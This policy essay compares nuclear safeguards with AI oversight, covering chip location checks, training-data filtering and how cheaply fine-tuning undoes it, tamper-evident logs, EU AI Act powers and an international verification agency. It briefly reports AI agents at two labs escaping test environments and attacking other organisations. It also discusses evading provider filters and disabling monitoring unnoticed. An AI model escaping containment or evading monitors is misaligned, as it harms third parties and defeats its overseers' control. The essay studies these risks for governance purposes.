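Smugglers may also switch to older chips that cannot produce signed reports, or Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. Others may obtain chips in ways that location checks on Nvidia's products would not detect. For example, CSIS mentions allegations that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

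BIS could learn more by testing the system. With the owners' consent, it could secretly move some chips, or relay their replies from another country, and count how many the checks flag. If Nvidia introduces its requirement in stages, BIS could also compare the number of chips inspectors find missing at neoclouds that already use the software with the number at similar neoclouds that do not. Choosing the first neoclouds at random would make that comparison much stronger.

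## Are built-in monitoring features intrinsic or extrinsic barriers?

A location check runs in a chip's firmware, but it doesn't stop a smuggler unless somebody notices a late reply and follows it up. The IAEA's definition counts design that helps inspectors as intrinsic, so a chip that can report its location has an intrinsic feature under that definition, but not under stricter ones. People disagree because they confuse whether a feature is part of the design with whether it hinders misuse when nobody is watching. Most built-in monitoring is part of the design but doesn't hinder misuse by itself.

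### Four ways to draw the line

The IAEA's definition is the broadest of the four. Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues, in *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*, use a much narrower one for a US government project on advanced reactors. They count as intrinsic only what impedes "the production, extraction, and/or utility" of material usable in weapons, and they note that the IAEA's definition differs. Their draft list has twelve attributes and leaves out safeguards. Some attributes describe the reactor, such as how much fissile material it can make in a year. Others describe the nuclear material, such as how many steps it takes to turn it into pure metal and how much radiation and heat it gives off. The last attribute covers features that could help a state cheat, such as refuelling while the reactor runs.

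The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) classifies some design features as extrinsic that the IAEA would classify as intrinsic. Its *Glossary and Acronyms* defines extrinsic attributes as those that depend on the "implementation of safeguards, operations, and facility details". Intrinsic attributes are inherent in the fuel cycle and usually concern materials and processes. The route of the pipes in a plant would therefore be extrinsic for the Council, but intrinsic for the IAEA because engineers design it. The Council chose these definitions because it was considering how analysts compare fuel cycles that may be 20 or 30 years away, when they know what the fuel will contain but not where the pipes will run or which country will own the plant.

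An older list comes from a committee that advised the US Department of Energy. NERAC's *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2000) divides intrinsic barriers into two groups:

- Material barriers: isotopic, chemical and radiological properties, mass and bulk, and detectability.
- Technical barriers: how unsuitable the facility is for weapons work, how hard it is to get into, how much material is available, how easily someone could detect a diversion, the skills needed and the time needed.

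Detectability appears among both the intrinsic and the extrinsic barriers. But NERAC puts the research it recommends on better seals, remote monitoring and surveillance entirely under extrinsic barriers. It also suggests planning camera positions in the first plant layout to make extrinsic barriers work better.

The table applies each definition to three features.

| Classification | Low-enriched fuel | A layout that gives a camera a clear view | The inspectors' camera |
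|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| NERAC | Intrinsic | An aid to extrinsic barriers | Extrinsic |
| National Research Council | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Chirayath and colleagues | Intrinsic | Not counted | Not counted |

Everyone agrees that the fuel is an intrinsic barrier and that the camera is not. People disagree about the facility's layout because engineers design it, but it helps only if someone uses the camera.

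NERAC came close to resolving this when it rated each barrier against different adversaries. Against a technically advanced state acting in secret, it rated the detectability of a diversion and the detectability of the material as moderate barriers. Against the same state acting openly, it rated the first "very low" and the second "not applicable", since a state that has announced it is making a bomb has no reason to avoid detection. It rated the isotopic barrier moderate even against the state acting openly.

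Even the narrow list of Chirayath and colleagues includes an attribute that depends partly on observation: the number of items a state would have to remove to collect one significant quantity. Moving hundreds of small fuel bundles takes more work than moving a few large assemblies, whether or not anyone is watching. It also gives a camera more chances to record the removal, but that benefit is lost if the inspectors leave.

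### Removing the observer

One way to separate the two questions is to ask whether the feature would still make misuse harder if nobody read the records, answered the alarms or visited the site. This assumes that the equipment is still running and nobody has tampered with it yet.

The test needs two more conditions. The first is that nobody will review the records later, because inspectors normally view recordings after the event, so a camera can be effective even in an empty building. The second is that the person planning the misuse knows nobody is watching, because even a broken camera may deter someone who thinks it works.

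| Feature | Where it is | What happens with no observer | Does it still hinder misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched fuel | In the material | A state must still enrich it much further for a bomb | Yes |
| Reactor core sealed for many years | In the plant | The fuel is still hard to reach, but nobody notices an attempt | Partly |
| Attachment point for a seal | In the plant | Nobody attaches or checks a seal | No |
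| Camera | In the plant | It records a diversion that nobody sees | No |
| Withheld model weights | On the provider's servers | Customers still cannot copy or retrain the model | Yes |
| Log | On the provider's servers | Evidence builds up unread | No |
| Automatic filter | On the provider's servers | It blocks what it recognises until people find ways around it | For a while |
| Location check | In the chip and on an outside server | Nobody follows up a late or missing reply | No |
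| Expiring licence | In the chip | The chip slows or stops, unless renewal is automatic | Depends on renewal |

The attachment point, the camera, the log and the location check are the only features that clearly fail to qualify as intrinsic barriers, because they exist to give somebody information. Designing them in from the start makes them cheaper and harder to tamper with, but it doesn't change that purpose.

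The reverse is also possible, as with withheld weights. This barrier is extrinsic by origin, like a treaty or an export rule, because it exists through the provider's decision not to publish the file. But it works even if the provider does not watch the customer.

Something like this test took place at Yongbyon when North Korea expelled the inspectors. The only barriers left were the spent fuel's radioactivity and the mixing of its plutonium with other elements, and these did not stop North Korea from separating the plutonium. This fits NERAC's rating of radiological and chemical barriers as "very low" against an advanced state acting openly.

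A "yes" in the table means only that the barrier does not depend on observation, not that it is strong. The National Research Council concluded that a highly motivated and technically capable state can overcome proliferation-resistance barriers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If a model's weights were released, only the chip-based AI features in the table would keep working. The log and the filter stay on the provider's servers, and the weights are no longer withheld. Developers can, however, remove dangerous material from the training text, so that every downloaded copy has the same gap in its knowledge. This is about the closest AI equivalent to low-enriched fuel.

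O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They wanted the models to know general biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. They used another model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on those parts, and a filter flagged any training document containing at least two of these terms.

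The strict version of the filter removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared nearly half of them. The whole two-step filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation that went into training.

The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

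The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of the best older safeguards, but it restored none of the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

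*Deep Ignorance*, a summary from EleutherAI, which led the research, in effect makes the observer-removal argument. Refusal training, input filters and other ways of suppressing knowledge a model has already learned are plausibly effective only when people reach the model through a service the developer monitors. Filtering the training data doesn't have that limitation.

Filtering training data has other limits. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it well, so a user who can find the right paper can supply what the model lacks. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, and it stopped the models from using the abstract in this way. But no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also seems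 to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour, since models trained without toxic text can still produce it.

The price of undoing the filter is low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full fine-tuning run of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200:

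10 chip-hours × 5 dollars an hour = 50 dollars

This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling it may be the real obstacle, because the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That is a fair point, but it also means the barrier is weakest against experts, who need the model least.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test of data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses, and checked how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 (on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect), but the filtered models' rose by only 0.071. On other proteins the two improved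 almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore removed most of the improvement from larger size on viral proteins and almost none of it on other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost 47 to 79 dollars.

Filtering a model's training data may also remove less of its capability than developers intend. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that a simple statistical tool could still extract predictions about mutations and virulence from Evo 2's internal signals without fine-tuning, and that these predictions were about as good as those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

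Researchers have since looked for ways to make the gap more durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less useful text, and finds that this becomes more effective as models grow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also train the model against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After removing medical documents from the training text, they interrupted training every 50 steps to show the model some of those documents and adjust its weights to make it worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker then needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

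| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with active suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression made the attack about 20 times as long. The trend with size is encouraging, but the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest, so the attacker needed about one ten-thousandth as much text as the developer.

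*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a reserved set of weights, which the developer can later delete. This method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could also keep two versions, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it. The developer would then need to withhold the weights of the complete version and check its users' identities, but could release the other version to anyone.

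### Acton's attack on "proliferation-resistant" technology

People in the nuclear field have long argued about whether technical barriers deserve the confidence placed in them. The physicist and policy analyst James Acton (2009) makes the sceptical case in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Acton starts from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's claim that some problems have no technical solution, and argues that the spread of nuclear weapons is one of them because it is a political problem. Ignoring politics, in Acton's view, makes the idea of proliferation resistance "at best irrelevant and at worst counterproductive", though Acton does not object to technology that makes diversion more difficult or easier to detect.

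The article's best examples are barriers that the host state can choose not to use. A breeder reactor has a core that produces energy, surrounded by a blanket of uranium in which high-quality plutonium builds up. Supporters proposed reprocessing the two together, so that the plutonium from the blanket would mix with the lower-quality plutonium from the core. But as Acton points out, nothing technical, legal or political would stop a state from reprocessing the blanket separately. Adding americium to fresh fuel, to spoil the plutonium it later produces, has the same weakness. It would work only if every foreign supplier sold only fuel containing americium and the state made no other kind.

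A technology designed to resist proliferation can also do harm if it is widely adopted. DUPIC is a process for reusing spent fuel from ordinary reactors in CANDU reactors. The process grinds the fuel up instead of dissolving it, so it is harder to adapt for extracting plutonium. It also makes the plutonium the CANDU produces less attractive for weapons. But if DUPIC sold well, more countries would own CANDU reactors, and they could legally switch to natural uranium and produce plutonium better suited to weapons. Acton concludes that this could leave the barriers lower than before.

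Defenders of proliferation resistance concede much of this. Pilat (2009), in *Proliferation Resistance*, a paper for a conference two months before the article appeared, accepts that no measure can physically prevent a determined state from getting the bomb. Technical barriers can still add cost and time, and may do much more against terrorists, who have fewer resources. Pilat sees the most promise in combining technical features with effective safeguards. Designing plants to be easier to safeguard is an approach that "spans the intrinsic and extrinsic divide".

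In *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities*, Bjornard, Bari and colleagues (2009) defend safeguards by design on more practical grounds. The nuclear industry learned after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl that it was cheaper to design safety in from the start, and they expect the same of safeguards. Their argument relies on inspectors being present to use the built-in features, not on technology defeating a state's political will, so Acton's examples do little to weaken it.

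NERAC had made the strongest claim for intrinsic barriers nine years earlier. It argued that politicians can cancel treaties, refuse access to inspectors and stop paying guards, so it helps to have barriers that they cannot cancel. Acton's breeder and americium examples are a good answer to that, because an owner can cancel a barrier that depends on continuing to buy a certain fuel. But low-enriched fuel already in the reactor remains a barrier after a change of policy, because it is still low-enriched.

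Experience doesn't settle the argument. According to an annex to NERAC's report, published by the U.S. Department of Energy, most if not all countries with nuclear weapons made them in dedicated facilities, not by diverting material from safeguarded power plants. The barriers around civilian plants may have worked, but it is equally possible that states wanting a bomb preferred to build their own plants, which no improvement to a civilian reactor would prevent.

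### When the barrier depends on who is misusing it

Acton's argument suggests an objection to the observer-removal test, which is that even the barrier provided by low-enriched fuel depends on institutions. The fuel is a much smaller obstacle to a country with an enrichment plant, such as Iran, than to a country without one, and export controls help determine which countries have these plants. Pilat likewise says that technical difficulty is "by no means purely intrinsic", since it depends on the adversary. Material barriers can also fade by themselves. For example, NERAC warns that the radiation protecting spent fuel weakens over decades.

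This is right, and it is a reason to specify whom a barrier is meant to stop and for how long. But low-enriched fuel still differs from a camera. A country without centrifuges cannot use the fuel in a bomb even if every inspector has left. The export controls took effect earlier, by keeping centrifuges out of the country, whereas the camera works only if someone reviews its recording of the particular diversion.

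The same goes for filtered training data. It may stop someone who knows little biology from getting help by downloading a model and asking it questions, but it will do much less against a laboratory that has the missing papers and someone who knows how to fine-tune. One developer's filter also doesn't limit what another developer publishes, just as one supplier's spoiled fuel doesn't help if the state can buy elsewhere.

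### Filters and licences that act automatically

Automatic enforcement is harder to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. A filter on a provider's servers can refuse a request without a person seeing it, so it does more than provide information, as a log does. But a person chose what the filter blocks and can change that choice within minutes, while nobody can change the uranium in a fuel rod that easily.

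Filters also get worse when nobody maintains them. If nobody notices and fixes the weaknesses, an attacker who finds a trick that works, as distillers did with Claude's hidden reasoning, could keep using it indefinitely.

With an expiring licence, the result depends on what "nobody is watching" means. If the authority that issues licences shuts down completely, the licences expire and the chips become very slow, for honest owners as well as everyone else. The barrier therefore becomes stricter when the people leave. If the authority's computer keeps renewing every licence but nobody checks how owners use their chips, the same hardware provides no barrier.

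IAEA safeguards have no equivalent to automatic enforcement. Inspectors cannot stop a reactor, and no seal is designed to shut one down if they fail to return. Automatic enforcement would therefore give AI regulators a power that nuclear inspectors have never had. Calling it "intrinsic" because it is in the chip would hide the most important fact about it, that somebody controls the renewals. For these features, it is more useful to ask who can change the rule than whether the rule is part of the design.

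### Whether the label matters

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic barriers arguably doesn't matter in practice. The IAEA wants both, and an inspector who can see the fuel clearly has no reason to care how the feature that makes this possible is classified. The National Research Council also found that officials had rarely used formal scores of proliferation resistance to make policy decisions, and that the scores had not revealed problems officials didn't already know about.

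That objection is largely correct for a plant under regular inspection. A strict definition can even do harm there if designers aim only to meet it. Highly radioactive material scores well on Chirayath and colleagues' list, but its radiation can spoil inspectors' measurements, and a layout that would make up for this earns no credit.

Labeling a barrier intrinsic or extrinsic matters when someone relies on the label to predict what will happen after the observers have gone. A government deciding whether to export a reactor to an unstable country needs to know which barriers would remain if the next government expelled the inspectors. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces the same question, but it already knows that it will not be able to monitor the copies people run on their own machines. If it has described its filters, logs and account checks as safeguards "built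 into" the model, it may overlook that the downloaded file will contain none of them.

The nuclear term "safeguardability" describes what most built-in monitoring provides better than "intrinsic barrier" or "extrinsic barrier" does. A camera bracket, a searchable log and a chip that responds to a location check all make it easier for someone to check how a technology is used. The term reflects both the designer's contribution and the need for someone else to do the safeguarding.

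## What must be in place outside the design for each feature to work?

A monitoring feature can affect how anyone uses a technology only if it covers the activity that matters, its data are authentic, someone independent of the monitored party can read them, and someone can act on what they show. Engineers can do a lot to make the data authentic and can improve coverage somewhat, but independent access and response depend mostly on laws, contracts and staff.

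| Condition | Inspected nuclear facility | Hosted AI model | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the activity | Declared sites, and more if the state agrees | Requests to that provider only | Chips that can report and are connected |
| Data are authentic | Sealed instruments sign their recordings | The provider writes its own logs | The chip signs its replies with a secret key |
| Independent reader | IAEA inspectors | Rarely anyone but the provider | Usually the customer or the vendor |
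| Someone can act | IAEA Board and UN Security Council | Provider closes accounts; some governments can fine it | Vendor stops sales; governments prosecute |

Misuse meets an effective response only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that monitoring covers 80 per cent of misuse, that the data are sound in 95 per cent of those cases, that an independent reader notices half of what sound data show, and that someone responds effectively to half of what the reader notices:

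0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.19

Perfect data would raise the result only from 19 to 20 per cent, while responding effectively 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 34 per cent. These figures are invented, and real coverage is probably lower, because people planning misuse will look for places that nobody monitors.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, but in 1991 the agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory history. Better cameras in the inspected buildings would not have helped. Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, but in practice it limited inspectors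 to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

Under its existing powers, the IAEA first began asking for design information earlier, taking samples to look for traces of nuclear material, and using satellite images. It needed new legal authority to see a state's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* describes as a standard text that states can add to their safeguards agreements.

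A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more about its nuclear activities. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, also from Brookhaven, explains that the agency can then question whether the declaration is correct and complete, and visit more locations if it needs to. Inspectors therefore check the declared activities and also look for undeclared ones.

But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. The table shows what the IAEA could conclude about the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024.

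| Safeguards in force | States | What the IAEA could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement without the protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
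| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | Nothing |
| Agreement covering specified items | 3 | Those items stayed in peaceful use |
| Nuclear-weapon state's voluntary offer | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as agreed |

The agency could therefore give its broadest assurance for about 40 per cent of the states. The number of such states was still 75 for 2025, according to *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

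### Hidden data centres and silent chips

No treaty requires states to declare their data centres, so an AI inspectorate would start with less information than the IAEA had in Iraq. It could look for large sites from outside. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, and that training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day:

3,600 kWh ÷ 24 hours = 150 kW

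A modern training run on 10,000 chips would use 14,000 kW if each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, used 1.4 kW. That much power is hard to hide in one place, but if the developer split the work among 100 sites, each would use only 140 kW, which is not unusual for a large shop.

The 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Satellite images and intelligence work would still help, because they make it riskier for a state to leave a large site out of its declaration.

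Chips that cannot report create a different gap. They may be in a known data centre where inspectors could count them, but a location server will receive no signal from them. Unless somebody keeps a list of the chips that ought to be there, the server's data can't distinguish a chip with no reporting function from one that doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting weaker hardware could make an agreement easier to carry out, but some AI work would then fall outside the rules.

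A third gap is inside the AI companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. No customer had asked them to, so identity checks and customer monitoring would not have prevented the attacks. Monitoring also has to cover a developer's own experiments, including those with unreleased models.

### Showing that a log is genuine

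An IAEA camera signs its recordings inside a sealed case, but an AI provider writes and stores its own logs and could edit them before showing them to anyone. Cryptographic commitments partly solve this problem. At the end of each day, the provider computes a short code from the complete log and gives it to an outside body. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if the provider later changed the log, the code would no longer match it.

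A commitment shows that nobody has changed the log since the provider committed to it, but not that the log was complete at the time. A provider could hide an experiment by never logging it.

One of the two systems Harack and colleagues propose addresses this by putting the commitment device in the data centre's network equipment, where it would process all the traffic. Inspectors would examine the building to make sure data had no other way in or out, much as inspectors at Rokkasho traced the pipes before the builders closed the rooms. The device uses well-understood technology, but nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install on a large scale.

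### Who can look inside an AI company

The IAEA checks facilities it does not own. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. AI developers, by contrast, mostly examine their own records. They have good reasons to look for hackers and for rivals copying their models, but weaker reasons to look for evidence that their own tests or safeguards have failed.

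The European Union has some of the strongest powers to examine AI companies. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer for documents. Under the current text of *Article 92*, it can also evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

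Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while they use it. The European Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The regulation does not specifically mention customers' conversations, but its list of what evaluators may see is open-ended.

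When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule makes sense, but it may count against some of the people who know the models best, because developers often pay for outside testing.

By early December 2026 the Commission had made little visible use of these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first enforcement test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

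The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt this, since both companies were testing their models at the time. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can examine a product on the market but not necessarily an experiment at the same company, a gap much like the one inspectors faced in Iraq.

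Elsewhere, outsiders depend more on the developer's cooperation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks they have found in using their models internally. But the developers write these documents themselves, and the law gives the state no general right to inspect the logs behind them.

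The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. Ansari points out that this approach depends on developers continuing to volunteer and provides no way to verify compliance if they stop. Private evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. METR's detailed findings about OpenAI's escaped agents show how useful an outside investigation can be, but METR cannot force a company to open its records.

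### From a finding to a penalty

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, and the case then goes through the Board to the Security Council. If the state does not correct the violation, the Board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials. The agency's members can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to suspend a persistent violator's rights.

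The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" at each step. In practice, governments on the Board have to agree that a violation has occurred. By 2022 the agency had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds it surprising that the agency still has no accepted definition of "diversion" or "non-compliance".

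Carlson argues that the Board must take a state's reasonable explanations seriously and needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, though inspectors don't have to find a bomb.

Iran's case shows how slow this can be. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, when some of the agency's questions had been open for more than six years. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says the Board then delayed its report to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to three to send the report. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says sanctions are unlikely.

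The same procedure worked better in 2006. After the Board reported Iran, the Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The main difference in 2026 is that the Council's permanent members disagree.

An AI provider can respond much faster by closing an account, though attackers often open another. Closing accounts also does not address misconduct by the provider. Chip smuggling falls under American export law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. This penalty should deter a reseller in the United States more than a buyer in a country that will not extradite.

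The EU can put pressure on the provider by fining it up to 3 per cent of its annual sales, which would be 600 million euros for a company that sells 20 billion euros' worth a year. Before imposing a fine, it has to give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

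The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to request that a company withdraw or recall a model. This could work well for a hosted model, which the provider can stop offering, but it would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Who can switch the monitoring off

Every monitoring feature depends on someone who could disable it. It matters who that is, and whether anyone else would notice.

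| Feature | Who can switch it off | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA seals and cameras | The host state | Yes, from a lost signal or at the next visit |
| A provider's logs and classifiers | The provider | Probably not |
| A chip's location check | The owner, by disconnecting the chip | Yes, if someone expects a reply |
| A chip's location check | The vendor, by changing the firmware | Only if someone examines the new firmware |
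| An expiring chip licence | Whoever issues the licences | The owner would, when the chip slows down |

North Korea and Iran could not hide that they had removed the IAEA's equipment, but an AI provider could stop examining a category of requests and people outside the company might not know. Regular commitments to an outside body would help because a missing one would be obvious. The outside body could also send test requests that the provider's classifiers should catch, then check whether those requests appear among the alerts.

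The vendor's government can also affect a chip's monitoring by requiring the vendor to add a function or by no longer requiring an existing one, and the chip's foreign owner has no say. Harack and colleagues point out that the location of important equipment, such as a licensing system, affects how states judge what would happen if one of them left an agreement. If all the licence servers were in the United States, another country's data centres could depend on American goodwill.

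### When the people watching misuse their position

People who run a monitoring system can use it for purposes other than the intended one. A provider that checks users' requests for signs of hacking could learn a competitor's plans. A government that can demand logs to find weapons research could use the same power to find its critics.

A chip company would find it hard to prove that its chips contain no back door. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and companies guard their designs closely. Publishing the firmware would not rule out a hidden circuit. These obstacles are a strong reason to move some monitoring functions off the main chip and into a separate device with one narrow purpose. Such a device could use older manufacturing technology, and rival states could inspect it or make it together. Harack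 and colleagues think these devices might take only months to develop and deploy, while new functions in AI chips would take years to become widespread.

The EU's rules raise a similar problem with the evaluators. The Commission can make a provider turn off logging of what evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But if an evaluator copied the weights, the missing log might have been the best evidence. Evaluators must protect confidential information and follow security rules, but keeping an encrypted log that neither side could open alone would be safer.

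The risk of abuse varies by feature. A location check reveals a rough distance, while a provider's logs may contain medical records, trade secrets and private conversations. Governments can therefore accept a location check with fairly simple protections. Access to logs needs stricter limits on who may search them and for what purpose, and someone outside the investigating agency should review the searches.

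### Whether AI could have its own IAEA

Harack and colleagues estimate which international agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
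| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimate for data centres is the most important one for an AI inspectorate, and it relies on a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. Suppose two countries agree not to train models on certain dangerous biological data. As a developer's computers work, they produce commitments to the training data, the code and the weights. The developer later sends the files to the neutral centre, where computers check them against the commitments. The other country supplies secret tests, which run on the files inside the centre. Only the result leaves the centre, so neither country sees the other's secrets.

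This would meet the conditions of authenticity and independence better than anything AI developers use today. The developer couldn't swap the files undetected, and its rival would choose the tests. It would also greatly reduce one country's need to trust the other's chips, if both had inspected the equipment.

A neutral centre would test only what countries sent it, so countries would still need to look for undeclared sites. It would also be a very attractive target for spies, and Harack and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to design a centre that could withstand them. Their assumptions about the technology are deliberately pessimistic, but their timetable depends on governments making a serious effort, which is a fairly optimistic assumption.

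Later work extends neutral inspection to chip factories. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique can protect a chip from tampering between its design and its manufacture. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips, and neutral authorities to verify the work without exposing companies' secrets. Such an authority could give buyers some assurance that a chip has no hidden functions, which the vendor cannot easily do alone. CSET's proposal for certified third parties to run location checks is narrower and could start sooner.

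Ansari describes a proposal by Belfield for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT. Both would rely on chip meters and proofs of training that are not ready.

An international AI agency would also have trouble enforcing its findings. The United States and China have the leading AI companies, and both have a veto in the Security Council, so if the agency reported either of them, that country could block any action there, however good the evidence. The agency could still publish its findings, and an agreement could let other members respond directly, for example by cutting off chip supplies or access to models. Those penalties would work best against countries that depend on imports, so the agency would have the least power over the United States and China, whose AI it would most need to check.
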